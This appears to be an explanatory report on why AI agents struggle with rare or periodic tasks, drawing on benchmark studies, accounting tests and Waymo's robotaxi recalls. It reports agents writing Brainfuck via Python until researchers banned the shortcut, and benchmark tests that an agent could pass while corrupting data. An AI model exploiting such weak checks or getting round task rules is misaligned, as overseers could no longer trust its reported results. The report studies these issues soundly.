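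The two strongest agents often avoided writing the obscure language. For Brainfuck, they wrote a Python program that produced the code, so they did most of the work in a language they knew well. When the researchers banned this, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 64 to 27. Agents might handle some rare business tasks similarly, by breaking them into common ones. But these agents could test every attempt without doing any harm, which isn't possible on a firm's live database.

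Weaker agents did not find the trick, and their scores on ordinary coding gave little warning of this.

| Agent's model | Real bugs in popular Python projects (SWE-Bench Verified) | Obscure languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

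A buyer who looked only at the first column would think Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally good. Obscure languages are an extreme case, and the gap on an unusual accounting task could be much smaller. Still, the choice of agent may matter far more for unfamiliar work than scores on routine tasks suggest.

### Why facts depend more on frequency

To know the deadline for a tax return, an agent must either have seen the date in training or look it up. It cannot discover the date by trial and error, as it can learn an unfamiliar language.

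Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, measured how closely OLMo-7B's recall of facts follows their frequency in its training data, which is public. They tested 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the training documents that mention both of its terms, here "France" and "Paris". The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the chance of a correct answer was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. In English, predicting that the model knew every fact with at least 108 documents, and no others, would have been right 82% of the time.

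Longer training did little to improve accuracy on these facts. English accuracy reached about 80% in the first eighth of the training steps examined and barely rose afterwards.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked at how models store facts. They tested whether one simple formula could take the model from any country to its capital:

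o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the model's internal representation of the country, o is its representation of the capital, and W and b are the same for every country. In OLMo-7B, formulas like this worked reliably for a type of fact once its pairs of terms had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for a second model and about 4,000 for a smaller version of OLMo.

These are correlations in fairly small models, and common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. Still, there is good reason to expect frequency to matter more for facts than for reasoning. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a research survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), contrasts reasoning skills, which models learn from common patterns and can transfer to new cases, with rare knowledge tied to one context. For example, models can do well on standard bar exams yet often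 invent answers about local statutes and lower courts' procedural rules. A model can apply what it learned from one contract dispute to the next, but it has to learn each court's filing rules largely separately.

Practice with month-end closes may help an agent with the year-end close, but the agent won't learn from it about a tax threshold that changed this year. The change may also be too recent to be in the model's training data.

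### Longer reasoning and looking things up

A model can have learned a rare fact and still fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they showed a model the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and checked whether it could supply the missing words. They then tested recall by asking ordinary questions about the fact, without the passage. They treated facts from the least visited fifth of pages as rare and those from the most visited fifth as popular.

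| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain from reasoning first | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

Reasoning cut the gap in recall from about 21 points to 12.5. This is surprising because a question such as where a band played its first concert doesn't require working anything out. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning helps the model retrieve facts it has already stored. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but at most a fifth of the facts they had not stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also found that reasoning improved recall in every model tested, and that less capable models benefited more.

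An agent that has time to reason may therefore remember an obscure but public tax rule, but it will not remember one that exists only in the firm's own manual. Page visits only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in training data.

Badhe and colleagues list retrieval among the proposed remedies for missing facts. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt, so the model no longer depends on its memory. This suits deadlines, rates and account codes, if the documents are current and the search finds the right one.

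Retrieval helps less when a model has the information but can't use it. The models in Sharma and Chopra's study had the full documentation of each language and still failed at most problems. The survey describes a similar result in medicine, where open-source models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt included the relevant signs. Retrieval also depends on the agent searching when it needs to. According to the survey, models often give fluent but wrong answers to questions about rare topics, without expressing doubt. A firm can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by requiring it to consult the manual before any rare task.

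### Written procedures

Unlike a reference document, a written procedure tells the agent what to do and in what order. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such procedures help. The benchmark has 87 tasks from eight fields, most of which would take a human specialist one to four hours. Each task comes with "skills", which are folders of written instructions that sometimes include working code or reference files. A skill must cover a whole class of problems and may not give away the answer to the task.

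The researchers tested 18 set-ups, each pairing a model with the software that runs its tools. Every set-up attempted every task three times with the procedures and three times without them, and an automatic check marked each attempt pass or fail. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without the procedures to 50.5% with them. All 18 set-ups improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

| Field | Tasks | Without procedures | With procedures | Share of failures removed |
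|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 50% |
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 31% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 27% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 21% |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 21% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 19% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 18% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 18% |

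Some individual gains were large. One task was to analyse hedge funds' holdings from their filings with the US financial regulator. No set-up completed it without help, because the agents could not find the right filings or misread their format. With a procedure that explained where to find the filings, how they are laid out and how to compare quarters, the pass rate was 68.5%. But across all finance tasks, agents with good procedures still failed two thirds of their attempts.

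Li and colleagues suggest that procedures help most in fields where training data contains few of them. That fits the argument about rare tasks, but they did not measure frequency in training or in use. Their figures don't fit this explanation perfectly either, since agents without procedures did better in natural science, the field that gained most, than in software engineering.

An ordinary firm would probably see a smaller gain than the average, because the benchmark's maintainers rejected tasks on which procedures made no measurable difference and chose unusually good procedures. These averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, against 6.2 for publicly available ones. The task set has also changed over time, so results from different versions are not directly comparable (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026).

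Tasks with short or medium-length instructions gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest instructions gained 0.7. Among the ten tasks that gained most, the researchers found that useful procedures often included a working script with sensible settings. Sharma and colleagues found an even larger difference between advice and code. When they gave weaker agents a written summary of how the strongest ones had solved the Brainfuck problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of the 80. It solved 64 with a small library of working code that contained no solutions. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the summary and to 53 with the library, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 7 with the library.

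### Wrong and outdated procedures

Procedures lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, by up to 7.4 points. Some gave a sound but needlessly complicated method. Others led the agent away from a simpler approach that would have worked, or towards a tool it could not fix when something went wrong. SkillsBench recommends that procedures state when they do not apply and offer a simpler fallback.

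Agents did much worse with procedures written by agents than with no procedure. In this part of the study, one agent wrote instructions for a task without solving it, and a fresh agent then attempted the task with those instructions. Pass rates fell by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points in the three set-ups tested. Bad advice was one cause, but in two of the set-ups, most of the agents whose records the researchers examined never opened the instructions. In the third, writing the instructions sometimes left too little of the run for the task itself.

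One agent that did use its instructions had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The instructions wrongly warned that the scan was in millimetres and included a script to convert the units. In both attempts, the agent ran the script without checking the units and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, although every other step was correct. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the automatic check to accept answers based on millimetres too, so the task may have been ambiguous.

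The agents in this experiment wrote their procedures before anyone had done the task, so the experiment does not show that agents are unable to write useful ones. A firm could instead have its agent write up a year-end close that it had just completed and have an accountant correct the draft, but SkillsBench did not test this approach.

A correct procedure can also become wrong when software, tools or data formats change, and few current systems look for such changes, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' skills. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that procedures in most collections aren't retested before they are reused. The risk is greater for a yearly procedure because it has twelve months to go out of date between uses.

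Comparing the procedure with the current system before each use would catch some of these faults, but a check that raised an alarm at every change would soon become useless. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) therefore treats a procedure as outdated only if something it relies on has changed. For example, a renamed account matters if the procedure posts entries to it by name, but a new logo on the login page does not. The paper's benchmark contains 174 constructed cases of outdated procedures and 107 from real software, along with harmless changes that should not raise an alarm.

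## Agent benchmarks and periodic work

Puzzles such as shift ciphers isolate the effect of frequency well, but firms don't buy agents to solve them. For evidence about paid work, firms look at agent benchmarks, in which agents attempt jobs such as fixing software or handling customers' requests. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that designers usually label these jobs by field, narrow skill or sequence of actions. Buyers can't tell from these labels which jobs are rare.

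### What benchmarks cover

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared agent benchmarks with the American labour market. They collected 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks, sampled the larger ones, and used a language model to match each task to the occupations and work activities in O\*NET. In a check of 90 tasks, human annotators agreed with the model about nine times in ten.

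The comparison covered 1,016 occupations. Benchmarks focus overwhelmingly on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. They include hardly any tasks from some other fields where people do most of their work on a computer, and where software agents could therefore plausibly help too.

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
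| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

About 60 of the 19,179 mapped examples are in the legal field. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to designers' preference for convenient fields, where tasks are easy to state and results are easy to check. The same preference probably works against rare tasks. A designer can grade thousands of code changes automatically by running each project's tests. To grade a year-end close, someone must first do the close correctly, and few companies will publish their books.

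The audit measures fields of work, not task frequency, so it bears on rare tasks only indirectly. Managers and lawyers have many daily tasks, and software engineers have rare ones, such as migrations. Wang and colleagues weighted work activities by their O\*NET importance scores, not by frequency. Hua and colleagues sorted O\*NET's task statements into 18 kinds of activity, such as analysis and record-keeping.

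A frequency audit would be a modest extension of this work. Once a researcher has matched the benchmark examples to O\*NET tasks, the frequency ratings for those tasks are easy to look up. Let mᵢ be the number of examples that match O\*NET task i, and rᵢ the share of workers who say they do it yearly or less. Then:

Rare share of the benchmark = Σ mᵢ rᵢ / Σ mᵢ

If 900 examples match a task that 2% of workers do once a year or less, and 100 match a task that 60% do once a year or less, the rare share averages 7.8%. The researcher could compare this average with the one for all computer-based work. The measure would be rough because O\*NET's task statements are broad. For example, "prepare adjusting journal entries", which Wang and colleagues cite, covers both ordinary monthly entries and the more awkward ones at year end.

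Even a benchmark that includes a rare task may check only part of the result. Hua and colleagues examined the tests for all 25 public "Integration" tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In 13 of them, an agent could hand in altered data and still pass. One task requires the agent to upload a file of user records to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and that a non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the rows with the original file. An agent migrating a database, a much larger job of the same type, could pass tests like these while losing or inventing customers' records. The flaw is easy to fix in this case, since one added check caught all three faulty scripts that had passed the original tests.

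### What people use agents for

The attention to software matches how people currently use agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools that connect agents to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Finance, business management and customer service accounted for 18% of the tools but only 5% of downloads. Downloads measure installations rather than use, and Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. On one registry that counts uses, the software and IT share was 80%.

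*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Individual customers, business customers and OpenAI's own staff all used it most often for tasks tied to software production. The jobs are also getting bigger. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request that a language model estimated would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. People who hand over a day's work at a time are presumably more likely to include an entire migration or accounting close.

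In November 2025, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use on Anthropic's Claude.ai website and 32% of the traffic from businesses that connect their own software to its models, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) shows that the website share had fallen to 19%, partly because programmers moved to Claude Code, a coding agent that splits a job into smaller pieces, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks. The business traffic outside the top ten in November isn't necessarily rare work, since the eleventh most common task may still come up constantly.

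Agents' choice of tools is even more concentrated. At a workshop for curators of biological data, described in *Agents for Everyone* (2026), 47% of the agents' 5,816 tool calls went to Bash, the command line. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports a share between 50.5% and 87.8% on DABStep, a data analysis benchmark, depending on the model and its settings. The commands that agents ran through Bash varied widely between workloads. An agent can read a log file and delete a live database with the same tool, so a count of tool calls can't show whether a task is rare.

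For seasonal work, the figures also depend on when researchers collect the data. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. Earlier editions of the index relied on seven-day samples, and Johnston and colleagues measured the mix of tasks over the 28 days before June 11. Samples that short will miss the tax season or the December close unless they fall in it. A firm that bases its operational profile on one month's logs can likewise give the year-end close a share of zero.

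### What reliability scores add

Reliability scores might reveal weaknesses that an average success rate does not show. Rabanser and colleagues, whose consistency and safety formulas appeared earlier, use twelve measures of reliability in four groups.

| Group | What the researchers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Whether results, actions and costs stayed the same |
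| Robustness | Reworded instructions, made tools fail, changed names and formats | Success compared with normal conditions |
| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was | Whether its confidence matched its results |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules | How often the agent broke them, and how badly |

The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks. The 165 tasks they used from GAIA require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves an airline's customers, for example by changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little.

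These scores are also averages over tasks, so they would usually not reveal that an agent is weak at one rare task. Suppose a benchmark has 99 routine tasks and one rare one. An agent always solves the routine tasks and says it is 90% confident each time. It always fails the rare task and commits a serious safety violation each time. The table shows its scores in two cases, assuming that it repeats the same actions at the same cost and that changed conditions don't affect it.

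| Measure | 95% confident on the rare task | 20% confident on the rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Consistency | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability | 0.994 | 0.997 |

Failing a task every time does not lower an agent's consistency, as in the earlier example. Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the success rate under normal conditions, and a task the agent never solves adds nothing to either rate. The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. One overconfident failure among 100 tasks therefore barely lowers the score.

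Discrimination does react, because it compares every success with every failure and gives the share of these pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. The invented agent has only one failure, so that failure is in every pair. If it had ten, the rare task would be in only a tenth of the pairs. However, the overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, so a buyer who looks only at that score won't see the problem. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones.

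The framework is still useful for studying rare tasks because the five runs give a success rate for each task, which a tester could compare with how often the task comes up in use. GAIA sorts its tasks by difficulty, so the tester would need another source for the frequencies.

The robustness tests are more relevant to seasonal work, where the software may have changed since the previous year. The researchers imitated such changes by renaming parameters, reordering fields and altering date formats. Most models scored near the maximum, although the tests covered only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. The models had more trouble with reworded instructions. These results suggest that an agent may cope with a year-end close in accounting software whose menus and field names are new, but they do not extend to a new tax rule, which changes what the agent has to do.

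An agent's results on one kind of work are also a poor guide to its results on another. Researchers at Princeton University note that the same agent's reliability scores vary substantially between benchmarks. A good record on refunds is therefore weak evidence that an agent will prepare the annual accounts reliably, even if it behaves very consistently.

### Tests of monthly accounting

AccountingBench, which the company Penrose released in 2025, tests models directly on periodic work. Models closed a real software company's books each month for a year, with a certified accountant's figures as the baseline. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Errors then built up until overall balances were more than 15% off, or about half a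 million dollars.

One month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so an uncorrected mistake stays in the books. Accumulation alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A new 1% error each month would leave the year about 12% out if every error went in the same direction, but typically only about 3.5% out if the directions were random, because the errors would partly cancel. The later months were therefore probably worse than the first, which fits the researchers' report that the models became erratic.

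The result is a reason to worry about long-running work, but it isn't evidence that rarity causes errors. The models did the same kind of job twelve times, and their books were least accurate after they had done it most often. A firm's yearly task may depend on months of routine work, so an agent that is able to prepare annual accounts could still get them wrong because of a mistake it made in March. Models newer than those of 2025 may stay accurate for longer.

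DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tests AI models with 101 questions on subjects such as classifying transactions, bank reconciliation and the month-end close. According to its *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), Opus 4.7 scored 79.2% overall in April 2026. It scored 92% on transaction classification and journal entries but 50% on the month-end close, its weakest category.

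The contrast suggests that models do worse on less frequent work, since a bookkeeper classifies transactions every day and closes the books once a month, but the score for the close probably rests on a small number of questions, because the 101 questions are divided among several subjects. If there were 14, for example, a score of 50% would mean seven correct answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. DualEntry also has a commercial interest in the result. Its co-founder argued in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* that models need controls and validation in the system around them, and a low score for general-purpose models helps a company that sells such systems. The scores may well be right, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

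Overall scores on the test have risen quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro led an early version of the ranking with 66.0%, according to DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*. GPT-5.4 had reached 77.3% by the time Opus 4.7 overtook it. In DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), Grok 4.5 leads 42 models with 84.2%. Better answers on any subject raise the overall score, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the close.

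The close also makes up a far larger share of DualEntry's test than of the jobs a firm does. Even one question about the close would be about 1% of the test, but if a firm classifies 1,000 transactions a month, the close is about 0.1% of its jobs. Poor performance on the close would therefore hardly change the firm's overall success rate, but it would show up in DualEntry's test, which scores the close separately.

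### Length, difficulty and rarity

A month-end close differs from a classification in many ways besides frequency. To classify a transaction, the model chooses an account for a single payment. To close a month, it may have to find missing invoices, record costs that suppliers haven't billed yet, reconcile the bank account and check that everything agrees. Suppose a question about the close takes eight steps, each with the 92% success rate of a classification, and one slip makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then

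0.92⁸ ≈ 51%

This is almost exactly the score that DualEntry reported, and the calculation doesn't take frequency into account. The eight steps are hypothetical, and a good agent may notice and fix some of its mistakes. But the example shows that length alone could explain the whole difference between daily and monthly work.

Agents do worse on longer tasks even where practice is plentiful. Wang and colleagues broke agents' work into steps and found that success fell sharply as the number of steps rose, even in software engineering, the field with the most benchmark tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found on GAIA that an agent's confidence is also somewhat less informative on harder tasks. An agent might therefore fail at a rare task, and not recognise that it has failed, simply because the task is hard.

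Documentation is harder to control for. Firms write fewer instructions for work that seldom comes up, so an agent may fail at a migration because nobody has explained the local system to it. Giving the agent equally good instructions for rare and common tasks would remove this disadvantage, but the disadvantage is partly a result of rarity. To predict how its agent will perform next December, a firm should test it with the instructions it will actually have. Testing it again with better instructions would help show why it fails.

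Doing a task rarely also affects agents differently from people. An accountant who last closed a year eleven months ago may have forgotten parts of the job. An agent whose model stays the same and that keeps no notes between jobs starts every job from the same state, so a long gap doesn't make it worse at the task. But the task may also have been rare in its training data, and its owners have had few chances to find its errors and improve its instructions. An agent can gain from practice only if it keeps notes or receives further training on its work.

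### A matched test

Testers could separate rarity from difficulty by comparing a rare task with a common one that requires nearly the same work. McCoy and colleagues did this with two ciphers, and a firm could look for similar pairs in its own operations.

| Routine task | Rare task | Work that both require |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciling the bank account each month | Reconciling balances between sister companies once a year | Comparing two lists and explaining the differences |
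| Copying sales records to a reporting database each week | Copying the same records to a new system once | Converting fields and checking that every row arrived |
| Restoring a deleted file from last night's backup | Restoring a file of the same size from an old archive | Finding the right copy and checking its contents |

The testers would match the tasks in each pair on the number of steps, the tools, the amount of reading, the time a skilled person needs and the number of irreversible actions. Specialists who don't know the purpose of the test could rate the difficulty of each task, and the testers would drop any pair with clearly different ratings. They would also have to record how often public text describes each task, since a task that a firm does once a year may be described often on the web.

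The agent should attempt each task many times, both with and without a written procedure. Suppose that without procedures it succeeds on 90% of the routine tasks and 70% of the rare ones, and that with equally good procedures for both it succeeds on 94% and 91%. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 3, so most of it came from missing knowledge that the firm can supply. If the gap had stayed at 20 points, the firm would have to look for another cause, such as a difference in difficulty that the matching missed.

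Real pairs will never match perfectly. For agents that keep notes, invented tasks allow a cleaner experiment, because the researcher can decide at random which task is rare. Half of the agents practise task A every day and meet task B only once, and the other half do the reverse. Let a and b be the success rates on the two tasks without practice, and f the gain from practice, assumed to be the same for both. The averages over the two groups are:

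Routine: [(a + f) + (b + f)] / 2 = (a + b)/2 + f

Rare: (a + b)/2

The difference is f, however hard the two tasks are. Suppose that without practice, agents succeed on 90% of A tasks (a) and 60% of B tasks (b), and that practice adds 5 points (f). Agents that practise A then succeed on 95% of their routine tasks and 60% of their rare ones, a gap of 35 points. Agents that practise B succeed on 65% of their routine tasks and 90% of their rare ones, a gap of −25 points. The average of the two gaps is 5 points, the true effect of practice. DualEntry's comparison resembles the first group alone, because its daily task is probably also the easier one.

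## Robotaxis in rare road situations

Waymo runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American cities and reports safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. These public reports describe what the cars did wrong and often why. They seldom show how many times the cars handled the same situation correctly, so they can prove that a weakness exists but not how often it causes failures.

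### The overall crash record

Waymo's latest figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles in five cities through June 2026. Compared with human drivers, the cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that the cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had roughly 1,025. Waymo (2026) said in its previous update that it counts crashes regardless of fault.

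Waymo made the comparison itself, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind it has passed peer review. Analysts cited by Quartz caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo says its human benchmarks are for surface streets, meaning roads other than freeways, so the comparison provides little evidence about freeway driving.

A crash rate also leaves out mistakes that don't cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance. Most of the events below involved no collision. They don't contradict the finding that the cars crash less than people do, but nobody could have predicted them from that finding.

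### The blackout of December 20, 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains what went wrong. The cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but at some of them a car asked Waymo's remote assistants to confirm that it was safe to go. These assistants advise the car but don't steer it. The blackout caused a spike in requests, the assistants fell behind, and some cars stood in traffic while they waited for an answer.

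The delays came when police officers were already directing traffic by hand at some junctions and the city had advised residents to stay at home. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that the company's cars were blocking emergency vehicles, and asked to have them removed. Waymo suspended its service that evening, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

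Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages. The requests made each car safer but became a bottleneck when many cars sent them at once. Most of the dark signals caused no problem on their own, so a test of one car at one dark signal could easily have missed the fault.

Before Waymo published this account, outside experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the assistants. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the connection might have failed, that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. In its account, Waymo confirms a backlog but doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't tell how much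 the sorting contributed.

People also disagreed about whether the event was rare. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that it was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time. A single car rarely encounters a citywide blackout, but a company that runs a thousand cars in California for years should expect one.

### How the backlog grows

An invented example shows how quickly such a queue can build up. Suppose a large fleet's assistants can answer 100 requests a minute, and a blackout causes 150 requests a minute. Let a be the number arriving per minute, c the number the staff can answer per minute, and t the minutes since the surge began. As long as a is greater than c:

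Requests waiting = (a − c) × t

Delay for a new request = requests waiting / c

After 30 minutes, 50 × 30 = 1,500 requests are waiting. A car that sends a request at that moment will wait 1,500 / 100 = 15 minutes for an answer, even though the staff have been working at full speed. If requests then fall to 50 a minute, the staff need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog.

The delay depends on whether requests exceed the staff's capacity. The same staff would keep up with 90 requests a minute, and removing a third of the 150 requests would be enough to stop the queue from growing. Waymo took this approach when it announced an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Hiring 50% more assistants would also work in the example, but most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Any firm whose agents hand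 decisions to people faces the same choice between reducing requests and adding staff.

On ordinary days, a company can staff for the average number of problems because cars on different streets run into unrelated problems at different times. But in a blackout, hundreds of cars run into the same problem within minutes.

The formulas leave out two opposing effects. A car waiting for an answer probably doesn't send many more requests, which limits the queue. But stationary cars also block other cars, which may then need help too. In pictures of the blackout, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another, and pointed out that freeing them might require answering some requests before others, which a queue that treats every car separately can't do.

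### Five recalls in a year

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued five recalls over situations that are a small part of its driving. Waymo owns all the cars and updates their software itself, so a recall is mainly a formal report to the regulator and may come after the fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the vehicle count for November, and the other counts come from Waymo's reports to NHTSA.

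| Recall | Situation | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | Update, November 5–17, 2025 |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | Interim limits by April 20, 2026 |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Update, June 16–29, 2026 |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Still in development in late November |
| November 2026 | Police directing traffic | 4,488 | Update complete on November 6, 2026 |

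The recalls cover many vehicles because the cars share software, not because thousands of them failed. In the flood case, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Before it had a full remedy, Waymo placed tighter limits on the weather in which the cars could operate and updated their maps, according to NHTSA. Developers can often keep a system out of a rare situation before they know how to make the system handle it.

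### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly but then drove on while the bus was still loading or unloading. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a conflict between a rule to wait for the bus and a rule not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include buses. The two rules had worked together until Waymo changed how its software predicts other road users' behavior. The new version, which most cars received in mid-September, sometimes classified the waiting car as obstructing the bus, so the car moved out of the way.

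Waymo found the first known case on September 22 and identified the cause in October. It decided on October 30 to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and all affected cars had it by November 17. The new software prioritizes waiting for the bus over clearing the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, from September 25 to November 14, and no collisions.

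In October 2025, NHTSA said the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, the 12 citations amount to roughly one per 1.2 million miles, but a fleet that drives this much regularly meets rare situations. NHTSA opened an investigation that month after one incident and considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The incidents continued after the update. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, had asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had counted 23 by January 2026, including some after the recall. Districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school.

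In at least one of these cases, a person gave the wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, a Waymo car with no passengers stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car had stopped and referred the decision to a person, as a cautious system should, but the person's answer led to the violation. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the robotaxi did, so the mistake was not unique to robotaxis.

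On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the fix had worked. The agency said most of the incidents in its earlier investigation had happened after November 17, 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and the period since the fix is much longer. Suppose there were six incidents a month during those two months, then two a month over nine months of school. The monthly rate would have fallen by two thirds, but 18 of the 30 incidents, or 60%, would have come after the fix. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered in each period.

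The later incidents show that passing a school bus had more than one possible cause. The update corrected the order of two rules, but it couldn't stop an assistant from misreading a video. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but a car can break the law without being cited, and part of that period was the summer holiday.

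### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction came back after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events in spring 2026.

- In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs closing a ramp and entered construction zones. Waymo had no need to rely on the signs alone, because the closures were planned in advance.
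- In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars on May 18 drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding another hazard.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group. In June it updated the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down when the car might be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures and give remote assistants more ways to help. Freeway rides resumed on June 25.

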